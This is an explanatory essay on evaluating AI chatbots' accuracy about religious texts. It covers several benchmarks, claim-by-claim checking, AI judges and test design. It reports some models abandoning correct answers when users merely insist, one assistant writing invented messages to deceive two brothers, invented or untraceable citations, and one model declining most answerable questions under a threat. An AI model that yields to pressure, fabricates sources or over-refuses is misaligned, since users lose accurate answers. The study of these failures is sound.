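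Models often give way in such conversations. *JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026) tested how eight AI systems advise Muslims on 140 dilemmas based on a hadith anthology by al-Nawawi. After the first reply, the user pushed back in one of six ways. Two AI judges scored the advice from −1 to +1 by whether it would leave a believer worse or better off. When users simply insisted or made a personal appeal, some systems' scores fell by about 0.6. When users cited a false authority, such as a misquoted ruling, the stronger systems checked it and improved on their first answers, GPT-5.5 by 0.24. The test concerned advice, not the meaning of texts, but it suggests that a user's persistence threatens accuracy more than a false citation does.

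An AI can change its answer without giving in to pressure, however. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to eight traditions, one of them secular philosophy. In one case, a practising Catholic who had to decide about assisted dying for a terminally ill father asked GPT-5.6 Terra to set the faith aside. The model then answered from secular medical ethics, and its score dropped from +1 to −1. That may be a failure for a counsellor whose task is to uphold the person's faith. But an AI answering descriptive questions should give a new answer when the user asks a new question, such as "What would secular ethics say?" A user who says "You're wrong about the gate" is still asking the original question. If the user names an ancient text that mentions the gate, the AI should look it up and change its answer if the text supports the claim.

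### A violent verse quoted against a religion

Another user writes, "The Qur'an says 'kill the unbelievers wherever you find them', so Islam orders Muslims to kill everyone else, doesn't it?" One bad reply agrees. Another says that Islam is a religion of peace and that critics take the verse out of context, without giving the verse or the context. A hostile reader will conclude that the AI has something to hide, and a curious one learns nothing. A better reply would be:

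> No school of Islamic law teaches that Muslims must kill all non-Muslims, but the Qur'an does contain a command to kill. Verse 9:5 says "wherever you encounter the idolaters, kill them" (Abdel Haleem's translation), and spares those who take up Muslim prayer and almsgiving. The verses on either side make exceptions for idolaters who kept their treaties and for those who ask for protection. Many medieval jurists read 9:5 broadly and used it to justify wars of expansion. Most modern Muslim scholars limit it to Arab tribes that had broken their treaties. Osama bin Laden quoted it in 1998 when he called for attacks on Americans.

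Every sentence here would be just as true if the user were a worried Muslim teenager. The AI might answer the teenager more gently, but it should still include the medieval jurists' views.

A developer can check for bias by swapping the religion, for example by asking a chatbot about 1 Samuel 15:3 instead of Quran 9:5. In the Samuel passage, the prophet passes on God's command to kill the Amalekites, including their infants. If the chatbot gives historical context for one passage but only quotes the other, it is favouring one side. The 2025 Model Spec counted selective emphasis and omission as ways of steering a user, which supports including both the command in 9:5 and its exceptions, but it did not specify how many neighbouring verses are enough. The answer should include the exceptions in 9:4 and 9:6, which directly limit whom 9:5 covers, but not a verse about mercy from another chapter.

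If the user then asks whether it was right to kill people for being idolaters, that is a moral question, and the AI can answer that it was wrong.

### A question from someone about to act

"I take insulin and Yom Kippur starts tonight. What does the *Shulchan Aruch* say about fasting when you're ill?" This is a descriptive question about a law code, but the person asking may well act on the answer within hours. It would be accurate to reply that the code requires adults to fast, with an exception for the dangerously ill. But somebody whose diabetes is usually under control may not think of themselves as dangerously ill. Nor is it enough to send them to a doctor and a rabbi and say nothing else. A good reply would be:

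> If fasting could endanger you, the *Shulchan Aruch* says that you must eat (Orach Chayim 618). This applies if a doctor says you need food, even if you disagree, or if you say you need food, even if a hundred doctors disagree. Fasting on insulin can be dangerous, so you should call your doctor before the fast and tell your rabbi what the doctor says. If your blood sugar drops during the fast, you need to treat it immediately.

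A student writing an essay on the same passage needs only the first three sentences. The AI can use words such as "I" and "tonight" to judge which person it is probably dealing with, and the latest Model Spec has a new part on reading such context. Under the 2025 version, a model should be more cautious and express uncertainty more clearly when the stakes are high. Neither rule specifies that an answer about a sixteenth-century code should mention blood sugar. The value of care comes closer to covering this case, since Newsroom America describes it as attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

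A genuine passage can also make a doubtful plan look approved. In one *JaleesBench* dilemma, a user wanted to reconcile two brothers by telling each one kind things the other had never said. Ansari, the Islamic assistant that looks up its sources, found a real hadith that permits untruths to make peace. It told the user the plan was "highly praised" and wrote the invented messages. The judges gave the answer the lowest mark, and Kadous and Olsen say Ansari misapplied the hadith.

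In his commentary on Muslim's collection, al-Nawawi records that some classical scholars took this permission to cover outright lies, while others, including al-Tabari, allowed only ambiguous wording. Ansari was wrong to present one side of this dispute as settled to someone who was about to act on it. The judges seem to have made the opposite mistake. Kadous and Olsen acknowledge that scholars have not yet formally reviewed their scenarios.

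### The same question to a general assistant and a church's app

What should a chatbot say if someone asks, "What does the Bible say about baptising babies?" A general assistant could answer:

> The Bible neither commands nor forbids infant baptism. Acts 16 describes the baptism of whole households without saying whether they included infants. Catholic, Orthodox, Lutheran and many other churches baptise babies, and some of them compare baptism with circumcision (Colossians 2:11–12). Baptists and most Pentecostals baptise only people who profess faith, citing passages such as Acts 2:38, where Peter says "Repent, and be baptized" (King James Version).

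An app that a Baptist church runs for its members can reasonably begin elsewhere:

> Baptists teach that baptism is for people who already believe. In Acts 2:38 Peter says "Repent, and be baptized" (King James Version), in that order, and no passage in the Bible describes the baptism of a baby. Churches that baptize infants reply that the households baptized in Acts 16 may have included some.

Both replies are accurate, and a Catholic could accept the second as a fair account of what Baptists teach. The app would be wrong to say "The Bible forbids infant baptism", because no verse does. A Catholic app would make the same mistake by saying that Acts reports the baptism of infants.

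OpenAI's rules allow such an app. In one example from the 2025 Model Spec, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model does so. OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction. It also says that in ChatGPT, other companies' settings should not introduce biases or omissions that make it harder for users to form informed opinions. A separate app has more freedom, so its developer has to decide whether to label the answers.

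The label is safest in the answer itself, since people forward answers. The developer can choose whose teaching comes first and how much space other churches get. But every product should give the same account of what Acts 2:38 says and state that other churches disagree.

### Scripture that nobody asked for

Someone who writes "My father died last week and I can't sleep" has not asked about any text. Some believers would want the AI to mention prayer or a psalm, and others would find it intrusive. Two studies show that general models rarely mention religion when replying to messages like this.

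*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026), a CEFE-AI initiative study, tested 27 models on 150 questions about subjects such as grief, marriage and honesty. Only about 8% of the answers mentioned any religion, religious practice or religious leader. The researchers also asked 1,125 American adults whether they would expect answers to such questions to refer to religion. The average response was about 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, where 3 meant "maybe".

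The 8% does not describe everyday questions in general, because the researchers started with 343 questions and kept the 150 with the greatest mismatch between what people expected and what models did. The survey also told people that they would read "ethical, moral or religious questions", which may have made them think of religion. One of the questions was "How old is the universe?" GPT-5.4 answered about 13.8 billion years, and the study treats the lack of any mention of creation stories as an omission. Most people who ask that question would probably be satisfied with that number.

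The study also concludes that models are more likely to mention religion on abstract questions about death or truth than on practical ones about grief or marriage. This conclusion is less certain because the results section lists grief among the topics with higher scores, while the discussion lists it among the lowest.

*JaleesBench* measured how often each system cited the Qur'an or a hadith in its first reply. When nothing in a dilemma suggested that the user was a Muslim, general models cited one about 2% of the time, while Ansari, which Kadous created, did so 97% of the time. When the researchers told the general models that the user was a practising Muslim, their rates on the same dilemmas rose to between 64% and 98%, so they were evidently able to cite scripture.

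Neither study shows that models describe religious texts badly, and a model that never volunteers a verse may still quote it accurately when asked. CEFE-AI filtered explicitly religious questions out of the chat logs it used, so it did not test whether models know what a verse says. An answer that mentioned an imam earned the same mark as one that explained a psalm correctly. *JaleesBench* counted citations without checking whether they were authentic or suited the case, so a system that invented a hadith in every reply would score 100%.

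Wingate and colleagues suggest that an AI could acknowledge religious resources as one possibility, or ask whether the user would like that perspective. For the person who can't sleep, a short offer at the end of the reply is enough: "If your family has a religious tradition of mourning, I can tell you about it." If the person has mentioned sitting shiva, the Jewish week of mourning, the tradition is already clear and the AI can speak about it directly.

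An AI should be more careful with an unrequested verse than with one the user asked for. People who ask about a verse are ready to look at it closely, but a grieving person is unlikely to check one they didn't ask for. Even an accurate verse can hurt, as the guru's remark about karma did in Chennai.

### Too many caveats and too much confidence

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec ranks the possible results from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Adding warnings to every answer therefore improves the wrong ones but makes the right ones worse.

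OpenAI gave only the order, but invented scores show how it works. Suppose the five results are worth 10, 8, 0, −10 and −30 points, and *p* is the probability that the answer is right. The expected scores are:

- plain answer: 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 30
- hedged answer: 8*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 18*p* − 10
- no answer: 0

The AI should answer without hedging when it is more than about 91% sure, hedge when it is between about 56% and 91% sure, and give no answer when it is less sure than that. If the penalty for a confident error is 100 points instead of 30, as it might be when an invented hadith ends up in a sermon, the AI should be about 98% sure before it answers without hedging. It can be that sure of a quotation it has just looked up, but seldom of an obscure one from memory.

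Caveats also stop being useful when every answer has one. Suppose five answers in a hundred are wrong. If the AI adds "please check with a scholar" to all hundred, the warning doesn't help the reader choose which ones to check. If it adds the warning to only ten, and those include four of the five errors, an answer with the warning has a 40% chance of being wrong, and an answer without it has about a 1% chance.

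The most useful caveats give the reader something to check. For example, a reader told that "Al-Bayhaqi called the chain weak" knows whose judgment it is and what to look for. A caveat like "Religious texts are open to many interpretations" doesn't help with any particular verse, because it applies to all of them.

The 2025 Model Spec distinguished a model's own lack of knowledge from questions that nobody can answer for certain. Chatbots can blur this distinction by writing "scholars disagree" about a hadith whose grade they can't recall. That is a claim about scholars, and it may be false. Saying "I don't know how critics graded this hadith" is humbler and more accurate.

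## Measuring faithfulness beyond the quotation

Suppose someone asks what the Bible says about a wife's loyalty to her husband, and a chatbot quotes Ruth 1:16, "whither thou goest, I will go" (King James Version). Ruth is a widow speaking to her mother-in-law in this verse, but the answer would pass any check on its wording because the quotation is exact and the reference is right.

A developer who wants to know how often this happens has to score more than the wording. Faithfulness, the degree to which an answer matches what its sources say, has at least six other dimensions, and an answer can fail on any of them while quoting perfectly:

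| Dimension | What a rater asks | A fault that a perfect quotation does not prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution | Does each view or saying belong to the person, book or school named? | Crediting the prayer in Qur'an 7:89 to the prophet Hud, when the speaker is Shu'ayb |
| Support | Does the cited passage back up the claim? | Citing Ruth 1:16 as a verse about marriage |
| Grade | Does the answer correctly report a named critic's verdict on a hadith? | Calling a hadith sound because al-Tirmidhi collected it, although he noted a weakness in it |
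| Coverage | Does the answer include the main positions, and say how common each is? | "Islam forbids music", with no mention of the scholars who allow it |
| No unmarked endorsement | Does the answer say whose belief it is reporting? | "Isaiah foretold the birth of Jesus", without "Christians believe" |
| Fitting abstention | Does the AI decline when it has no support for an answer, and only then? | Guessing a grade, or refusing to say which Gospel mentions the shepherds |

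For texts other than hadith, the third dimension can include the status of a passage, such as whether the last twelve verses of Mark are original. Coverage involves proportion as well as completeness. *Ansari* (2026), a paper on the Islamic assistant of that name, treats presenting a minority opinion as mainstream as a substantive error "even when it sounds right".

### Missing references and invented ones

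Incomplete references may be more common than invented hadith, which get most of the attention. In *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (July 2026), Akbar, Hussain and colleagues asked people in Australia and the United Kingdom to put questions about Islam to any chatbots they liked. The researchers wrote fifty questions in ten sets and based their conclusions on five sets, or 25 questions. The answers came from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek and Dola AI.

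Missing hadith references were "common". Answers would cite Muslim's collection without giving the hadith's number, or write "scholars have said" without naming any. They also often merged the views of different scholars into one. Possibly invented references were "rare". The researchers rated the systems at about 4.4 out of 5 for explaining the Qur'an and 3.0 for hadith. The lowest ratings were for sensitivity to the different schools of law (2.3) and legal reasoning (2.1).

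The contrast between "common" and "rare" is weaker evidence than it seems. The paper gives no error counts, model versions or figures for agreement between raters. It defines a possible invention as a reference that looked authentic but lacked the details needed to trace it. A made-up hadith credited to "Sahih Muslim" without a number would fit both that definition and the category of missing references, so some of the common errors may be inventions that nobody traced.

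A missing number is a fault even when the hadith is real, because the reader can't easily check the hadith. The researchers also asked a chatbot the same question, about the meaning of faith in Islam, on two phones. The answers were similar, but one mainly cited recognised Islamic websites and hadith collections, while the other relied partly on social media and discussion forums. A rater who looked only at the text of the answers would have scored them about the same.

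### Rulings by school, and when to decline

Questions about one school of law are a good test of attribution, because a ruling can be correct for one school and wrong for another. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, August 2025) presents a test built from the *Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia*, a reference work that sets out the positions of the four Sunni schools. The test has 120 questions in Arabic and English, with a separate answer for each school, which makes 960 items. The paper reports results for six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Fanar.

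Developers have since replaced these models, so the scores are out of date. GPT-4o did best in English, with 46% of its answers fully correct, 38% partly correct and 17% wrong. In Arabic, the language of the encyclopedia, only 28% were fully correct, but most of the difference was in partly correct answers, and the share of wrong answers rose by only two points. GPT-4o's English score also varied by school, from 56% for Hanafi questions to 37% for Maliki ones, so it was less reliable for Maliki users than its average suggested.

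The researchers then took a tenth of the questions and told the models to say "I don't know" if they had the slightest doubt, "or you will go to jail". In Arabic, Gemini declined 90% of the questions, answered 9% correctly and got 1% wrong. Counting only errors would miss that it was probably declining many questions it could have got right, since without the warning it had answered 26% of the full Arabic set correctly. In English, with the same warning, Gemini declined only 20% and got about 40% wrong. GPT-4o declined no English questions and got about 45% wrong.

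Scoring abstention therefore requires two figures: the share of given answers that are wrong and the share of answerable questions that the system declines. A chatbot that declines everything gets a perfect score on the first and the worst possible score on the second. Every question in this test has an answer in the encyclopedia, so the test can show whether a model declines questions it can't answer, but not whether it recognises questions that the sources leave open.

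### Checking an answer claim by claim

A long answer may contain one false statement among ten true ones, so a single verdict on the whole answer is crude. Mouhoub recommends adapting methods such as FActScore, which other researchers introduced in 2023 for checking long texts one fact at a time. A basic version works like this:

1. Split the answer into short claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others.
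2. Find the passage that the answer cites for each claim, or search for one if it cites none.
3. Decide whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it.
4. Divide the number of supported claims by the total. If an answer makes eight claims and the passages support six, it scores 75%.

The first step can change the answer's meaning. If a program shortens "According to the Hanafi school, crab is forbidden" to "Crab is forbidden", it removes the attribution and turns a report into a ruling. The last step doesn't penalise omissions, so an answer that says only "Some scholars forbid music" would score 100%. To score coverage, experts have to list the main positions beforehand.

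Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTruthQA-4K*, marked the exact characters that are wrong in an AI's answers. Their data include 1,000 questions about Islam, answered by a 9-billion-parameter version of Fanar. Experts found at least one false or unsupported claim in 497 of the answers, and 686 errors in total. If the main answer was right but the evidence for it was false, they labelled the answer as false and marked only the evidence. The marking therefore distinguishes a wrong answer from a right one with an invented quotation, and a developer would need to fix these two problems differently.

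*Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (Ziani, August 2026) describes training Google's Gemma 4 12B to decide whether an answer contains a false claim, and then to pick the true answer from six options. On 600 Arabic questions about Islam, the model labelled 93.5% of the answers correctly and picked the right option for 89.5% of the questions, for a combined score of 0.912 out of 1.

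That score is probably too high, because Ziani's training material includes 600 items from the same data set, and the program may have trained on some of its test questions. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) reports the official results of the contest for which Ziani built the program. The organisers kept their test questions secret and gave credit for the right option only if the program had also labelled the answer correctly. The best team scored 0.882 on the Islamic questions, or 0.859 when its program had to judge the answer before it received the options.

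Detectors did much worse on another part of the contest, for which the organisers chose questions, on many subjects, that models tend to get wrong. The best detector scored 0.77 there, down from 0.94 on the easier practice questions. The score is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one, so guessing would score 0.5. The contest allowed only models with up to 13 billion parameters and banned looking anything up, so a larger system with a library of texts might do better.

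A program can also detect an error without being able to correct it. When asked which of Muhammad's Companions died last, Fanar named Anas ibn Malik. Ziani's program correctly labelled this as false, but then picked Anas from the list of options instead of the correct answer, Abu al-Tufayl.

### Where claim checking fails on sacred texts

Claim checking works well for verse numbers and names, but less well for figurative language. In one of Jesus's parables, "the lord commended the unjust steward" (Luke 16:8, King James Version), so a program might accept the claim that Jesus approved of fraud. Most commentators think the master is praising the steward's shrewdness. Allegory can also make a program reject a true claim. Rashi reads the Song of Songs as a poem about God's love for Israel, but the poem opens with "Let him kiss me with the kisses of his mouth". With only the biblical text, a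 program would find no support for this account of Rashi's reading, so it also needs Rashi's commentary.

Legal terms are often narrower than the everyday words that translate them. Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues (2026), in *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering*, asked when the time for Fajr, the dawn prayer, begins. The correct answer is "at true dawn", the first light that spreads along the horizon. A small model that could look up passages replied that it begins at dawn, "i.e., sunrise time". In Islamic law, the time for Fajr ends at sunrise, so someone who followed this answer would miss the prayer every day.

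The same term can also mean different things in different schools. In most schools *wajib* and *fard* both mean "obligatory", but Hanafis use *wajib* for a duty one level below *fard*. Atif and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions for their AI judge did not allow for such differences. A judge that treats the two words as synonyms would wrongly accept the claim that Hanafis class the night prayer *witr* as *fard*, when they class it as *wajib*.

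Sources can also contradict each other. In 2 Samuel 24:1, God moves David to count the people of Israel, but in 1 Chronicles 21:1, Satan does. If an answer says "God told David to hold a census", the program's verdict depends on which book it finds first. The program needs to search for every account of an event and have a fourth verdict, "the sources differ". The answer itself should name both books.

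Some questions have more than one good answer. Ziani describes a question about which verse makes fasting obligatory. The reference answer was Qur'an 2:183, which says that God has prescribed fasting, but Fanar gave 2:185, which tells people to fast in Ramadan. Both answers are defensible, but the reference answer allowed only one. Bekhouche and colleagues had tried to revise or remove such questions and must have missed this one. Legitimate disagreement between scholars makes open-ended answers hard to score consistently unless the expected answer has clear limits, as Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced IslamicTurathBench.

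Removing questions with more than one acceptable answer makes scores more consistent, but it also removes the cases in which a chatbot is most likely to present one opinion as the only one. It would be better to keep these questions and list every acceptable answer with its source. Raters could then separate errors from valid minority opinions, as Mouhoub argues tests must do.

### AI judges and human raters

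Reading thousands of answers is slow, so researchers often use a language model to mark them. In *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?*, a pilot study published in October 2025, Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues had GPT-4o, Ansari and Fanar write an essay on each of fifty titles from blogs by Islamic scholars, then used two AI judges to assess the essays. The first judge, which used OpenAI's o3 model, looked up the references and scored all 150 essays from 1 to 5 on six criteria. The second compared the three essays on each title and named the best and worst.

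| System | Average of six criteria | Islamic accuracy | Citations | Named best for accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.93 | 3.38 | 8 of 50 |
| Ansari | 3.79 | 3.68 | 3.32 | 42 of 50 |
| Fanar | 3.04 | 2.76 | 1.82 | 0 of 50 |

The judges disagreed about which system was the most accurate. The first put GPT-4o ahead on average, and the second chose Ansari for 42 of the 50 titles. The judges were probably responding to different things, though a system can lose most comparisons and still have the higher average if it wins the others by large margins. One human reviewed the judges' output and changed nothing. Good prose also raises the averages, because four of the six criteria concern writing, such as structure and originality. These system versions are out of date, but the disagreement is a reason not to trust a ranking from a single AI judge.

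Researchers often measure agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

If two raters disagree on 10% of answers, and would disagree on 50% if they marked at random, α is 1 − 0.1/0.5, or 0.8. By convention, 0.8 is reliable and anything below about 0.67 is too low even for tentative conclusions. In the study of school-specific rulings, two human raters reached 0.82 in English and 0.69 in Arabic. GPT-4o's agreement with the humans was nearly as high, at 0.77 and 0.68, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's was only 0.46 in Arabic. This is fairly good evidence for using GPT-4o as a judge in that study. But GPT-4o also drafted the questions and reference answers, which people then checked, and it was one of the models tested.

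An AI judge can also be too generous. *When AI Is Your Pastor* (Chao, 2026) tested 14 newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 120 scenarios about Christian doctrine and pastoral care. Three AI judges gave 8,792 answers scores out of 100. Many of the scenarios ask for guidance rather than a report of what a text says, but the method would suit either.

Chao then had GPT-5.4 play five reviewers: a Southern Baptist, a Catholic, an Eastern Orthodox Christian, a Presbyterian and a member of the Assemblies of God, a Pentecostal church. In 92% of 1,680 comparisons, the simulated reviewers as a group gave a lower score than the judges, and the average gap was about 9 points. They also reported 1,528 faults that the judges had not, including 177 cases of glossing over a disagreement and 152 false claims about sources.

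The simulated reviewers agreed closely on theological and pastoral quality (α = 0.88), but GPT-5.4 simulated all of them, so this mostly shows that its ratings are consistent. A real Baptist and a real Catholic might well disagree about an answer on baptism. Chao describes the exercise as preliminary and was recruiting ministers, theologians and chaplains to check the results.

The study also found that better coverage can come with lower accuracy. When Chao told the models to compare perspectives, they scored 90.9 on questions that divide churches, up from 88.7 without instructions. But false claims about sources, which a test of coverage alone would have missed, became their most frequent fault, with 54 in 2,198 answers.

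### When raters from different traditions disagree

Low agreement among raters usually suggests carelessness or vague instructions, but low agreement between traditions may mean that the answer is one-sided. Suppose three Catholics and three Baptists rate an answer about infant baptism from 1 to 5. The Catholics give it 5, 5 and 4, and the Baptists give it 2, 1 and 2. The average of 3.2 makes the answer look mediocre, though none of the six gave it a 3. The raters within each group nearly agree, so carelessness is unlikely. The answer has probably presented Catholic teaching as what the Bible says.

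A report on such a test should therefore give agreement within each tradition separately from agreement between traditions, and show the lowest group's average, here the Baptists' 1.7, next to the overall average. Developers can also avoid some disagreements by asking a more precise question. A Sunni and a Twelver Shia rater may differ over whether "This hadith is sound" is correct, but both could accept "Sunni critics grade this hadith sound".

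Cantwell Smith judged an account of a religion by whether believers recognised it as their own. A developer could apply this test by asking each rater, "Is this a fair report of what your tradition teaches?" Smith exempted facts that outsiders can establish, and the developer should do the same.

### One answer scored on every dimension

Suppose a user writes, "I follow the Maliki school. Does it approve of holding the funeral prayer for someone who died abroad?" A chatbot replies:

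> Yes, the Maliki school approves of it. When the king of Ethiopia died, Muhammad announced the news and "the people stood behind him in rows" for the prayer (al-Bukhari, in Muhsin Khan's translation). Sunni critics grade this report sound. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools also approve of the prayer, but the Hanafi school does not. The *Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia* gives the positions of all four.

Atif and colleagues use this ruling as an example of their data. Al-Shafi'i and Ahmad ibn Hanbal approved of the prayer, but Malik and Abu Hanifa did not, because they considered the prayer for the Ethiopian king a special privilege of Muhammad. The chatbot's answer is therefore wrong about the one school the user asked about. On a scale from 0 to 100, a rater who counts the correct items for each dimension would score it like this:

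| Dimension | Score | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quotation | 100 | The only quotation is exact. |
| Attribution | 80 | Four of five are right: al-Bukhari and three of the schools. |
| Support | 80 | The sources support four of the five claims cited to them. |
| Grade | 100 | Sunni critics do grade the report sound. |
| Coverage | 100 | Both positions appear. |
| No unmarked endorsement | 100 | Every ruling has a school's name attached. |
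| Fitting abstention | 100 | The encyclopedia settles the question, so the chatbot was right to answer. |

The average is 94, although the user would end up believing the opposite of what the Maliki school teaches. Counting attribution and support double would lower the average only to 91.

Chao deals with this problem by capping the total score when an answer has a serious fault. In that test, an answer that misrepresents a named tradition on a question that divides churches can score no more than 74. A fault that defeats the purpose of the question caps the score at 49, which is a fail. The second cap fits here because the user asked about only one school. Somebody has to decide which faults are serious, and should do so before seeing the answers.

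An average over a whole test can also hide serious faults. Suppose one system scores 94 on each of 100 answers, all with minor flaws. Another scores 100 on ninety answers and 40 on the other ten. Both average 94, but the second seriously misleads one user in ten. A developer should therefore publish the share of answers with a serious fault and the scores for each dimension.

### A test set with unsettled questions

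Most of these tests cover one religion in one or two languages. A broader test could have 600 questions, 100 each on Islamic, Christian, Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist and Sikh texts. Each hundred could be made up like this:

| Number | Type of question | Example | What a good answer does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | Settled | How many chapters does the *Bhagavad Gita* have? | Gives the answer, 18 |
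| 30 | Named parties disagree | Does Islamic law approve of the funeral prayer for someone who died abroad? | Reports each school's position |
| 20 | No settled answer | Who wrote the Letter to the Hebrews? | Explains that nobody knows and names the main candidates |
| 10 | False premise | Where in the *Gita* does Krishna say "Whatever happened, happened for the good"? | Explains that the popular saying is not in the *Gita* |

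Every question should appear in English, in the language of the source, and in at least one other language that many followers of the religion speak, such as Urdu, Spanish, Hindi or Thai. The answers should report the same facts in every language. Gemini behaved differently in Arabic and English, so a developer can't assume the answers will match.

At least three raters from each tradition, including someone from a smaller community within it, should mark the answers alongside scholars from outside it. Universities with different religious backgrounds already work together on AI tests. Kadous and Olsen cite a multifaith framework from Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva. Human experts should also take part of the test so that readers can compare their results with the models' results. Gaben and colleagues had experts answer 148 of their 3,465 questions.

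The organisers should keep most of the questions secret and replace some each year, because developers may train models on anything public. They should also avoid reading too much into small differences in scores. If a model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong, the margin of error is about plus or minus 6 percentage points, so the test could not reliably distinguish it from a model that gets 13 wrong. The margin could be as wide as 22 points for the 20 unsettled questions in one tradition, but only about 9 for all 120 unsettled questions combined.
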